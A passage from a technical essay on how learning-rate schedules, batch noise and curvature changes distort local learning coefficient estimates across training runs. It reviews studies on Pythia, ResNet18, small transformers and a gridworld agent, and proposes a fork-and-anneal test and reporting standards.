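where C is the covariance matrix of the batch-gradient noise. The curvature cancels because the parameters spread less in a steep direction, but each unit of spread costs more loss.

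The formula counts only directions that have had time to settle, which takes about 1/(rh) steps. It also underestimates the height in very steep directions, where the true height is twice the formula's value at rh = 1 and infinite at rh = 2. Doubling the batch size halves C and therefore the height. Ordinary momentum with coefficient μ multiplies the height by about 1/(1 − μ).

Adam divides weight i's update by √v̂ᵢ + κ, so the height is (r/4) Σ cᵢ/(√v̂ᵢ + κ), where cᵢ is the noise variance of that weight's gradient. If noise dominates the gradients and κ is negligible, the height is r/4 times the sum of the noise standard deviations. It is still proportional to the learning rate, but quadrupling the batch size only halves it.

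Suppose a tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers the gap from 0.05 to 0.005, and the basin stays the same. The LLC estimate rises by 0.045 × nβ, which is 1.35 at nβ = 30 and about 3,257 at nβ = 72,382, Watanabe's value for a million examples. If the LLC of the minimum is 20, the estimate at the larger nβ rises from about −3,599 to −342, even though the degeneracy hasn't changed. At nβ = 30, the rise would be too small to notice in a whole-model estimate in the hundreds, but it could matter for an estimate of a single attention head.

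Strong localization doesn't remove this effect. A large γ suppresses the slope term mainly in shallow directions, but batch noise is usually largest in steep ones. If a model's predictions match the data distribution, the covariance of the per-example gradients equals the Hessian. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the sampler still recovers 99% of the height in a direction with curvature 100.

The height also varies randomly from one checkpoint to the next. If 40 directions contribute equally, its standard deviation is about 22% of its mean. For a mean height of 0.05, a change of one standard deviation shifts the estimate by about 0.3 at nβ = 30 and by about 810 at nβ = 72,382. Estimates at neighboring checkpoints can therefore differ widely at low temperatures even if the basin has not changed.

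### How much loss annealing removes

The height formula predicts that annealing lowers the loss in proportion to the drop in the learning rate. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found roughly this in language models. They compared each annealed run with a constant-rate run at the point where the two had the same sum of learning rates. Across several schedules, the difference in loss was approximately proportional to the reduction in the learning rate. The rule failed for sudden cuts, where it predicts an instant drop but the loss fell more gradually, as it would if shallow directions take longer to settle. Luo and colleagues also derive their more exact law for a quadratic loss with fixed curvature, so sinking alone can explain the shape of these loss curves, though this does not rule out sharpening.

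Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted the validation loss with one term for the sum of learning rates so far and another for annealing. The fit predicted the loss under new schedules to within about 0.3%. In a fit to 20,000-step runs with a peak rate of 0.0002, the annealing term has a coefficient of 0.411. If the term's memory parameter is 0.999, the top of the range that worked well for them, a slow decay to a tenth of the peak lowers the loss by about 0.07. That would raise an LLC estimate by about 2.2 at nβ = 30 and about 5,400 at nβ = 72,382, so the worked example above is realistic.

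Tissue and colleagues also found that the gradient norm falls as the learning rate falls. Sinking predicts this too, because the average squared length of the full-data gradient is (r/2) tr(HC), where H is the Hessian. If H and C stay fixed, cutting the learning rate r tenfold reduces the gradient norm by a factor of about 3.2. A falling gradient norm late in training may therefore be caused by the schedule and not mean that learning has ended.

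*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen and Li, 2024) studies this schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and anneals it only at the end. The paper compares the loss to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the valley walls while moving quickly along the river, and annealing lets them drop toward the water.

*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) tested this picture on a 160-million-parameter transformer and a small image classifier. The loss along a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase was valley-shaped. The loss fell steadily along the line from the checkpoint at the start of annealing to the one at the end. Early in annealing, the parameters moved in directions of higher curvature than they had just before it, as expected if they were moving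 down steep valley walls.

### How the learning rate limits curvature

The learning rate also limits how sharply curved a region training can stay in. In full-batch gradient descent with learning rate r, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom along a direction of curvature h by 1 − rh. If h exceeds 2/r, the distance grows at every step and the parameters leave the region. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that the largest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/r and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. A learning rate of 0.02 gives a limit of 100, and cutting the rate to 0.002 raises the limit to 1,000.

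For Adam, the limit applies to the curvature after rescaling by the optimizer's divisors. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives it as

(2/r) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is the averaging coefficient for the gradient (unrelated to the β in nβ). At the common value of 0.9, the limit is 38/r. The paper points out that the ordinary curvature can keep rising even when the rescaled curvature has reached its limit. An LLC estimate with an ordinary Gaussian penalty depends on the ordinary curvature, so the limit does not directly bound the estimate.

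Several studies of transformers trained with Adam or AdamW found that curvature rises when the learning rate falls:

- Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, trained GPT-style models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule at three learning rates. The largest rescaled curvature fell during warmup, stayed near the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again during annealing.
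- Belloni and colleagues found that the largest ordinary Hessian eigenvalue of their transformer also rose during annealing.
- Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured released checkpoints of five language models. In the two with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, curvature was flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it fell.

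Rofin and colleagues used a measure closely related to an LLC estimate. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and averaged the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions. Up to a constant factor, a strongly localized sampler returns the same quantity when the loss is the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. The checkpoint is always an exact minimum of that loss, so the jump cannot come from the sampler sinking to a lower loss. They do not claim that annealing causes the sharpening, because their evidence is correlational. But it would be a strange coincidence if, in both runs, curvature rose on its own at the point chosen for annealing.

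Kalra and colleagues also found rising curvature in OLMo-2 7B. They estimated curvature from the smallest step along the current update direction that raises the loss. This evidence is weaker because, after a short warmup, the learning rate falls along a cosine for most of the run, so the rise in curvature could also come from the length of training.

Sharpening doesn't always catch up after the learning rate is cut. Cai, Huang and colleagues (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. (Yuhang Cai, the first author, did not write the MNIST study discussed earlier.) At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, canceled the downward curvature, and simulated training at a range of learning rates to find where it became unstable. During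 the constant-rate phase, the actual rate was often close to this limit. After a moderate cut, the limit could drift back down toward the new rate as curvature rose, but after a large cut it stayed well above the new rate for the rest of the run. At small batch sizes, once the early phase was over, training was stable at every rate they simulated. In that case the learning rate probably isn't what limits curvature, so a rise in the estimate under annealing is more likely to come from sinking.

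Cai and colleagues also found that downward curvature persisted throughout pretraining, though it was typically less than a tenth of the largest upward curvature. Annealing brings a checkpoint closer to the valley floor, but it does not necessarily make the checkpoint a local minimum.

The effect of sharpening on an LLC estimate depends on which directions become steeper. At a cutoff γ/nβ of 10, a direction whose curvature grows from 100 to 1,000 contributes 0.495 instead of 0.45, so sharpening in only the few steepest directions barely changes the estimate. Increasing every curvature tenfold has the same effect as lowering the cutoff tenfold, which raises the estimate considerably when the curvatures have no gap, although the true LLC stays the same. Sharpening is therefore not by itself evidence that the network has become less degenerate.

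### The ResNet18 experiments

The best-known evidence that training settings affect LLC estimates comes from Lau and colleagues. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset with stochastic gradient descent and varied one setting at a time.

| Setting varied | Values | Other settings | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
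| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

The experiments used five random seeds per configuration, and the LLC was estimated every 1,000 or 2,500 steps. The sampler's settings were fixed within each set of experiments so that the estimates would be comparable. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The learning-rate and batch-size results were similar in repeat runs with a momentum of 0.9. Stronger L2 penalties also lowered the estimates, although the loss used for sampling did not include the penalty.

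Lau and colleagues interpret the pattern as a preference for simpler networks. However, the height of the parameters above the floor is about

r tr Σ / (4m(1 − μ))

where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples, m is the batch size and μ is the momentum. All three changes that lowered the estimate also increase this height. They also tend to keep training in flatter regions, so sinking and sharpening predict the same direction in every row of the table.

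The loss gap cannot be larger than the training loss, which fell to about zero in most runs. For 50,000 images, Watanabe's nβ is about 4,600, so at a training loss of 0.001 the gap can lower the estimate by at most 4.6. Larger differences between late checkpoints at that loss would need a cause other than sinking. At earlier checkpoints the training loss is higher, so sinking could explain larger differences.

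Near-zero loss is another problem, because the curvature of the cross-entropy vanishes as predictions become confident. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.99 has roughly a tenth of the curvature with respect to its outputs, but both losses look like zero on a plot. The runs also covered very different amounts of training, with learning rates that sum to 150 over 30,000 steps in the slowest run and 6,000 in the fastest. A lower estimate at a high learning rate could therefore just mean that the network had trained further. Matching the runs by training loss instead of step number would reduce this problem, and re-estimating each one after the same short annealing phase would remove most of the difference in height.

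### What Pythia's schedule predicts

Biderman and colleagues trained each of the Pythia models, released in 2023, for 143,000 steps. The learning rate rises for the first 1,430 steps and then falls along a single cosine to a tenth of its peak. The table shows how much the loss gap would lower an estimate over such a run, assuming constant batch noise and a height of 0.05 at the peak rate.

| Step | Learning rate, share of peak | Height above the floor | Shift at nβ = 30 | Shift at nβ = 72,382 |
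|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.050 | −1.5 | −3,602 |
| 35,000 | 0.88 | 0.044 | −1.3 | −3,188 |
| 72,000 | 0.55 | 0.028 | −0.8 | −1,998 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.014 | −0.4 | −1,049 |
| 120,000 | 0.16 | 0.008 | −0.2 | −569 |
| 143,000 | 0.10 | 0.005 | −0.15 | −362 |

Sinking would therefore produce a smooth rise with no plateaus, fastest around the middle of the run at about 36 per thousand steps for the larger nβ. After step 120,000 the learning rate changes little, so those checkpoints are easier to compare with one another than with checkpoints from the middle. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the whole rise would occur in the last 10% to 20% of the run, where it could look like a late developmental stage.

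Sharpening also predicts a late rise, because Adam's stability limit grows tenfold after warmup. Ji and colleagues measured a late rise in the Fisher trace of Pythia-1B, which is consistent with this prediction. Sinking cannot explain their result, because they used the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss. But the trace also depends on the size of the weights, and we cannot tell from one model with one schedule whether the learning rate caused the rise.

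Leaving out the earliest checkpoints does not solve the problem. Wang, Tang and Qi studied how predictable weight updates are, using only Pythia checkpoints from steps 7,000 to 129,000, after warmup. Over that range, the learning rate still falls from nearly its peak to about 12% of that peak.

### Warmup and step decay

During warmup, the rising learning rate pushes the estimate down because batch noise moves the parameters to higher loss and the stability limit on curvature falls. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) finds that when training reaches this limit, instability raises the loss for a while and lowers the curvature until training is stable again. Twelve of the 154 Pythia checkpoints come from warmup. At those checkpoints, most of the loss gap comes from what the model has yet to learn, so the schedule is a minor part of the distortion.

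A step decay cuts the learning rate, often by a factor of ten. The height in a direction with curvature h then shrinks toward its new level over roughly 1/(2rh) steps, where r is the new rate. At a rate of 0.001, that is 5 steps for a curvature of 100 and 500 steps for a curvature of 1, so the estimate rises quickly and then more slowly. If checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, the rise looks like a jump, so any plot of the estimates should mark every learning-rate cut. Raising the rate again has the opposite effect. It increased the validation loss in the experiments of Tissue and colleagues, so the estimate should fall.

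### The fork-and-anneal test

To separate sinking from sharpening, a researcher can copy the training run at a checkpoint, quickly anneal the copy, and estimate the LLC again with the same sampler settings. Let w₀ be the original checkpoint and w₁ the end of the annealed fork, and let E₀ and E₁ be the average losses of their draws. The change in the estimate splits exactly into two parts:

nβ [ Lₙ(w₀) − Lₙ(w₁) ] + nβ [ E₁ − E₀ ]

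The first bracket is the fall in the checkpoint's loss, and the second is the rise in the draws' average loss. If the parameters just move lower in the same basin, the draws settle at the same average loss as before and only the first bracket changes. If the basin sharpens, the draws settle at a higher average loss.

The table shows both outcomes for an invented basin with 40 directions of curvature 100 and a floor at a loss of 2. The loss starts 0.05 above the floor and ends 0.005 above it. The sampler uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300.

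| Checkpoint | Loss at the checkpoint | Average loss of the draws | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.050 | 2.606 | 16.7 |
| Annealed, same curvature | 2.005 | 2.606 | 18.0 |
| Annealed, curvature doubled | 2.005 | 2.635 | 18.9 |

If the curvature doubles, the estimate rises by 2.2, with 1.35 from sinking and 0.85 from sharpening. The sinking part can be computed from the full-data loss at two checkpoints, without a sampler. The sharpening part is harder to measure. With 100 independent draws per estimate, the difference between the two averages, multiplied by nβ, has a standard error of about 0.6, so detecting a change of 0.85 takes closer to 1,000 draws per estimate.

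The fork also keeps learning while it anneals, which lowers the floor. This adds to the first bracket and subtracts the same amount from the second, so it can hide sharpening. A second fork that continues at the original rate for the same number of steps shows roughly how much of the change is ordinary learning. Shorter forks learn less, but they must be long enough for the loss to settle. Tissue and colleagues found that the validation loss kept falling for 300 to 1,100 steps after they started raising the learning rate again, so it makes sense to hold the fork at the low rate for about a thousand steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* that good annealing settings carry over from small models to larger ones, so a small model may be enough to choose the fork's length.

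Running forks of two lengths is a further check. Sinking down steep walls ends quickly, while sharpening should continue throughout the fork, as it did after the moderate learning-rate cuts in Cai and colleagues' runs.

Averaging the weights of recent training steps can test for sinking without changing the learning rate. In a quadratic basin, the loss at the average of k independent positions is on average 1/k as far above the minimum as the loss at a single position, so averaging ten would give the second row of the table. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules for language models, describes averaging as an alternative to annealing. With averaging, the run never trains at a lower rate, so it has no chance to move into a sharper region. If annealing raises the average loss of the draws and averaging doesn't, the low learning rate probably caused the sharpening.

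Averaging also works for published models without a saved optimizer state, since neighboring checkpoints can be used in place of recent steps. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the model also moves along the valley between them, and the average may be a point that training never reached. The average should therefore be checked to confirm that its full-data loss is lower than that of each checkpoint in it.

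To test whether the learning-rate schedule caused a rise in a published curve, one would fork the run at checkpoints before and after the rise, anneal both forks to the same low learning rate, and compare the new estimates. If the difference disappears, the schedule produced it. Otherwise, the network changed in a way that the current learning rate does not explain, though the sampler's settings still determine how large the change looks. Forks of 2,000 steps at ten checkpoints would take 20,000 training steps, about 14% of a Pythia run, and control forks would double that.

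No published study appears to have used this test with LLC estimates. The closest work is on learning-rate schedules. Wen and Li describe keeping one main branch at a constant rate and starting a separate annealing phase from it whenever they need a finished model. Luo and colleagues branched runs at chosen steps and then held the rate constant. Both studies compared losses, and neither estimated learning coefficients.

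## Comparing estimates across a training run

The change in the LLC estimate between any two checkpoints of a run can be split into two parts, as in the fork-and-anneal test. One part is the change in the checkpoint's loss multiplied by −nβ, which the loss curve already shows. Any further information in the estimates has to come from the other part, the change in the draws' average loss.

### What cancels in each comparison

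The level of an estimate is the hardest thing to compare, because it depends on the curvature cutoff γ/nβ and on the reference loss.

Comparing estimates within one run to find the direction of change is safer, because constant errors cancel. Sampling noise also partly cancels if every checkpoint's chains use the same random seed, and therefore the same noise and batches. Errors that change during training do not cancel. These can come from changes in the loss gap, the height at which batch noise keeps the loss, the size of the weights, or the sampler's accuracy. Furman and Lau tuned the sampler once for each size of deep linear network and found that the acceptance probability varied widely between networks of similar size. They attribute this to local geometry, which also differs between checkpoints.

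Adding a constant to every estimate, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the curve's peaks and troughs at the same steps, but adding a steady trend moves them. Suppose the true curve peaks at step 10,000 and, near the peak, falls by the square of the distance from it, measured in the natural log of the step. If sinking toward the valley floor adds 1 to the estimate for each unit of log steps, the peak appears at about step 16,500. Plateaus are less reliable than peaks and troughs. The estimate is flat whenever the checkpoint's loss and the draws' loss fall at the same rate, so a plateau can appear even if nothing has stopped changing.

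For two components at the same checkpoint and on the same data, the reference loss cancels and the estimates differ by nβ(E_A − E_B), where E_A and E_B are the average losses of their draws. Differences in the components' loss gaps and in the size of their weights do not cancel.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* ranks attention heads by their estimates. In the second layer of a small transformer, heads with low estimates did simple jobs, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and heads with high estimates had memorized a larger number of common token sequences. Clustering the heads by how their estimates changed over training, without using their functions, recovered the same types. This is good evidence that the ordering is informative, although a head's functional type and the size of its weights may be related.

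The same paper also estimates coefficients on a subset of the data, such as computer code. The loss on a subset can have a nonzero gradient at w* even after training has converged. If w* is a minimum of the full loss, it is also a minimum for any one head's weights, but the gradients on code and on other text only have to cancel, so neither has to be zero. Two heads that continue repeated patterns had nearly equal estimates on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. Removing that head did more damage to predictions on text with punctuation and special characters, so in this case a separate experiment supports the ranking.

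### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* is the main example of identifying training stages from a curve of learning coefficient estimates. It covers the language model of about three million parameters and a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that performs linear regression. The regression model reads input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear function and predicts the next output.

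Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each curve with a Gaussian process, took its slope with respect to the log of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. The four choices they list as affecting the boundaries are the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of steps or log steps, and how close to zero the slope must be. Peaks and troughs are more reliable boundaries than the other plateaus because switching between steps and log steps can change which slopes count as nearly zero but cannot move the points where the slope is exactly zero.

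The table gives their results for the language model (LM) and the regression model (LR). The fourth column is −nβ times the change in loss, which is how much the estimate would have changed if the draws' average loss had stayed the same. The value of nβ is 21.7 for LM and 66.7 for LR.

| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change from loss alone | Actual change in estimate | What changed in the model |
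|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +50.6 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow another |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +26.5 | +22.5 | Learned common longer sequences and began using position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | +3.9 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.7 | +8.6 | Heads that continue repeated patterns formed |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +7.4 | +1.8 | None found |
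| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.3 | +21.4 | Learned the best prediction that ignores context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +147.4 | +149 | Learned to infer the function from context |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | +4.7 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | +3.3 | −44.1 | Same, and many normalization weights went to zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +1.9 | +3.6 | None found |

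In LR1 and LR2, the estimate rose by almost exactly the amount that the falling loss accounts for. The match is only approximate because the table uses test loss and the sampler uses its own data. The checkpoint's loss fell by 2.53 over these two stages, while the average loss of the draws barely changed. If the draws had settled just above the bottom of the network's basin, their loss should have fallen too. More likely, the sampler's noise erased most of what the network had learned, so the draws were about equally bad at every early checkpoint. With γ = 13.3, the penalty lets a weight in a flat direction move by about 0.27, which is a lot for a network of this kind.

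The language model's draws were probably just as damaged. Uniform guessing among its 5,000 tokens has a loss of 8.5. If training started near that loss, the table implies a final loss of about 4, and any final learning coefficient estimate above about 97 would mean that the draws predicted worse than uniform guessing. The plots for repeat runs reach roughly 150.

### Testing the argument about estimates away from minima

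Hoogland and colleagues give three reasons for trusting estimates at checkpoints that are not minima. Lau and colleagues recovered known coefficients at the end of training as well as at constructed minima, Chen and colleagues got sensible results during training, and Hoogland and colleagues' own estimates were stable once γ was large enough.

The first reason applies only to networks that had nearly finished learning. The second rests on a toy model in which some estimates during training were negative. The toy model still supports the claim that the coefficient can rise as the loss falls, because its 6-cornered critical point has a lower loss and a higher theoretical LLC than its 5-cornered one.

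The third reason is the weakest, because an estimate can be stable without being accurate. For example, if draws from every checkpoint end up at about the same loss, the estimate smoothly follows the loss curve.

The matches with behavior don't settle the question either. Learning to use context lowers the loss, so the regression model's loss curve alone would show the first two boundaries, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. They also found the boundaries first and then looked for changes in behavior, and these changes don't line up closely with the boundaries. For example, heads that later work together to continue patterns begin to connect in LM2, before any measurable change in attention. The language model's boundaries are better evidence because its loss curve doesn't show them.

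They found that the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian revealed only one of the regression model's four boundaries, and concluded that curvature misses what the LLC detects. The largest eigenvalue began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC estimate was still rising. But the estimate's rise matches the fall in loss, which the Hessian doesn't include, so the two would disagree even if the estimate contained no information about degeneracy.

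The first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared in all five seeds. In three of the language-model seeds, LM5 split into two stages. Reproducibility across seeds rules out chance, but a distortion caused by the loss or the schedule would also be reproducible.

### Falling estimates while the loss is nearly level

In LM3, LR3 and LR4, the estimate fell while the checkpoint's loss also fell slightly. A shrinking slope or movement toward the valley floor can't explain this, since both push the estimate up. The draws' average loss must have fallen more than the checkpoint's: 0.25 against 0.18 in LM3, 0.25 against 0.07 in LR3, and 0.71 against 0.05 in LR4. These are the stages where the estimate gives the most information beyond the loss curve.

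The fall in LR4 is the most convincing. The regression estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2 across sampler seeds, so a fall of 44 is far outside the sampling noise. The fall of 12.3 in LR3 is about twice the standard error of a difference between two independently seeded estimates. The dip in LM3 is small, but it recurs across training seeds.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the regression model's estimate fell because of its normalization layers. Many weights in those layers went to zero, so the output stopped depending on many other parameters. That would be a real increase in degeneracy, which is consistent with the free-energy formula. They note that existing theories of stagewise learning predict only rising complexity.

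Growing weights could also explain the fall in LR3 and LR4, since they can lower an estimate made with fixed γ even if the network computes the same function. Hoogland and colleagues plot the norm of the weights beside the estimates, but they sampled every checkpoint with the same γ. Repeating the estimates for these stages with γ rescaled to each layer's weights would show how much of the fall remains.

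### Compressibility in the Pythia models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for a way to check LLC estimates without a sampler. They rounded every weight in a model to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. A model that needs more values is harder to compress and should have a higher LLC.

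They tested Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains of 100 or 200 steps. They used checkpoints from step 2,000 to 90,000 and left out the rest because of apparent instability in the original training. They also left some of the checkpoints in this range out of the linear fits. Over part of each run, the critical number of values rose linearly with the estimate, with R² of at least 0.98. For the two smallest models in the fits, the rounding method already failed at step 90,000.

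The correlation may arise only because both quantities rise with the training step, as Urdshals and colleagues' plots show. Two smooth rising curves almost always correlate well. For example, across ten checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from step 2,000 to 90,000, a straight line relates the logarithm of the step to the fourth root of the step with an R² of 0.98, though neither has anything to do with compression. Correlating the changes between neighboring checkpoints would be a harder test. The smallest models would suit it best, because their estimates do not rise smoothly.

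The theory in the paper predicts the direction of the relationship but not its size. It gives the bits needed per weight as (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where ε is the allowed increase in loss. For λ = 300, a billion parameters and ε = 0.5, this is 0.0000003 bits. Going from 30 to 32 values adds 0.09 bits per weight, so a change in λ of a few hundred should have no detectable effect. The formula is also linear in the logarithm of the number of values, whereas the fits are linear in the number itself.

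Other ways of compressing the models agreed less well:

- Rounding without first choosing the best range of values gave worse linear fits.
- Splitting weight matrices into smaller factors gave a mostly rising relationship that leveled off late in the 6.9B model's run.
- Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the estimates.
- Noise proportional to each weight behaved as expected, while noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated picture, probably because the weights changed in size.

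The result for fixed-size noise is the most worrying, since it is the perturbation most like that of a strongly localized sampler.

Urdshals and colleagues list three difficulties with the estimates:

1. The convergence theorems for SGLD assume conditions, such as shrinking step sizes and long chains, that don't all hold for neural networks.
2. Estimates depend on the inverse temperature in a way that theory does not fully explain. They could not get stable estimates at Watanabe's value. (The paper calls that value too small, but nβ = 30 is far smaller, so it must mean too large.) They therefore compare only checkpoints of a single model with the same settings, on the hypothesis that the effect of temperature doesn't confound such comparisons.
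3. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they call unrealistic.

The hypothesis in the second point fails if the loss gap changes during training, because the gap causes an error proportional to nβ. The third point also affects comparisons. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 300 means the draws' loss is 10 above the checkpoint's. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 for these models, so the draws would be worse than guessing whenever the checkpoint's loss exceeds 0.8. In the bracket study, when the draws were this bad, the curve of estimates was nearly the loss curve upside down.

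The Pythia result is therefore weak evidence that the estimates put the checkpoints of one run in a sensible order. It doesn't show that they do so better than the loss or the step number would, and it isn't evidence that their absolute values are accurate.

### Phases of a reinforcement-learning agent

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with the regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The agent is a mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere in the grid in others. During training, the mouse first moves up or left at random (phase 1), then heads for the corner and picks up the cheese if it lies on the way (phase 2), and finally goes straight to the cheese (phase 3).

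Across 25 training runs, the average estimates in these phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations between runs of 6, 47 and 85. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen phase 2 agent would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen phase 3 agent only about 2% of the time. The order of the phases is therefore reliable, but the standard deviation between runs is 20% to 40% of the average estimate in each phase.

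The paper remarks that the estimator approximates the true LLC near any local minimum of the regret, which clearly covers phase 3. It is doubtful that phases 1 and 2 are local minima, because the mouse would do better in phase 1 if it stepped toward adjacent cheese slightly more often, and training eventually leaves both phases. They may be plateaus or saddles, where the policy is steady but a downhill path exists. In the same remark, the paper recommends using one fixed regret function to compare agents trained on different mixtures of episodes. This is good practice because it keeps differences in the scale of the objective out of the comparison.

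As with the transformers, the estimate's steps up between phases largely mirror the objective's steps down. A mouse that moves only up and left passes through about 10 of the other 120 cells, so it finds randomly placed cheese about 8% of the time. By a rough calculation, its regret is about 0.5 when 60% of episodes place the cheese at random, while regret in phase 3 is almost zero. At nβ = 1,000, this fall in regret alone would raise the estimate by about 500 if the draws' regret stayed the same. The actual rise was 300.

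The regret is also bounded, unlike the cross-entropy. If the sampler moves too far, the regret reaches that of a generic policy and can rise little further, so the estimate no longer reflects the geometry. The paper lists this as a pitfall when choosing settings.

In every run, the estimate declined gradually during the second half of phase 3, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. According to the paper, the estimate declined because training found simpler representations of the same policy. As in LR3 and LR4, the loss cannot produce this pattern, but growing weights could.

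### Circuits and differences between seeds

A 2026 forum post describes a more skeptical test of whether the estimate shows when a circuit forms, using a small autoencoder of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied. The individual features appeared around step 700. Much later, in some runs, the effective rank of the weight matrix jumped from about 1.81 to 2.00. The estimate was higher at that jump than at random points of the same run, so it tracked the late change in rank rather than the earlier appearance of the features.

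Only about a quarter of 20 seeds showed a clean plateau followed by a jump, so training a single network could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about how such networks develop. The estimate also changed about three times as much during training on a less sparse dataset, where no such jump occurs, as it did on the standard dataset.

The post is informal and gives no sampler settings, so its numbers deserve less weight than the qualitative result. The comparison between datasets is also weaker than its author suggests, because changing the sparsity changes the loss and how far it falls, and a larger fall in loss raises the estimate by itself. The post is still a fair warning that a large change in an estimate does not imply that a circuit has formed. The timing of a change relative to an independent measurement in the same run is more informative.

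### Reading a rise between two checkpoints

An invented run shows how to take a rise apart. The published estimates are 17.46 at checkpoint A and 20.15 at checkpoint B, with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a step size of 0.0001. The reader doesn't know what happened in between, which is the following:

- **Geometry:** A has 40 directions with curvature 100, and B has 44 such directions.
- **Weight size:** the weights in the layer with these directions grew by 25%, which lowered all 44 curvatures to 64.
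- **Noise height:** the learning rate fell tenfold, so the height that batch noise maintains fell from 0.05 to 0.005.
- **Slope:** one further direction, in another layer, has curvature 10, and its gradient fell from 1 to 0.3.

Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it and adds one more.

| Estimate | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.46 | 20.15 | 2.69 |
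| Step size reduced until the estimate stops changing | 15.82 | 19.03 | 3.21 |
| A annealed briefly to B's learning rate | 17.16 | 19.03 | 1.87 |
| Linear term subtracted from the loss | 18.43 | 19.28 | 0.85 |
| γ rescaled to the size of the weights in each layer | 18.43 | 20.25 | 1.82 |

The differences between the rows show how much each factor contributed to the published rise. The sampler's overshoot contributed −0.52, the noise height +1.34, the slope +1.03 and the weight size −0.97, which leaves 1.82 for the geometry. The true LLC rose by 2, because each new direction adds one half. The published rise is about 50% larger than the geometric part, and the error would have been larger if the distortions had not partly canceled. Correcting in a different order would move about 0.1 between the weight-size and geometry contributions.

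Sampling error can hide differences this small. With 1,000 independent draws per estimate, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.2, so the split is only just feasible. The copy of A must also be annealed briefly enough that its position along the shallow direction barely changes, or the slope's contribution will be counted in the row for the noise height.

Most published curves don't come with enough information for a reader to attempt this. A report would need to include:

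- nβ, γ, the step size, the number of chains and steps, the burn-in, the batch size, any preconditioning and its constants, and whether these stayed fixed across checkpoints. The table of settings that Carroll and colleagues provide covers most of this.
- The checkpoint's loss and the draws' average loss at every checkpoint, measured on the same data.
- The norm of the full-data gradient and the size of the weights in each layer at every checkpoint.
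- The learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimizer at every checkpoint.
- Loss traces that include the burn-in, for checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the run.
- Estimates at a second cutoff and a second step size for at least a few checkpoints, including those on either side of any claimed transition.
- The number of training seeds, the spread between them, and whether the sampler reused its random seed across checkpoints.
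- Every chain or checkpoint left out, with the reason, and the smoothing and tolerance used to place stage boundaries.
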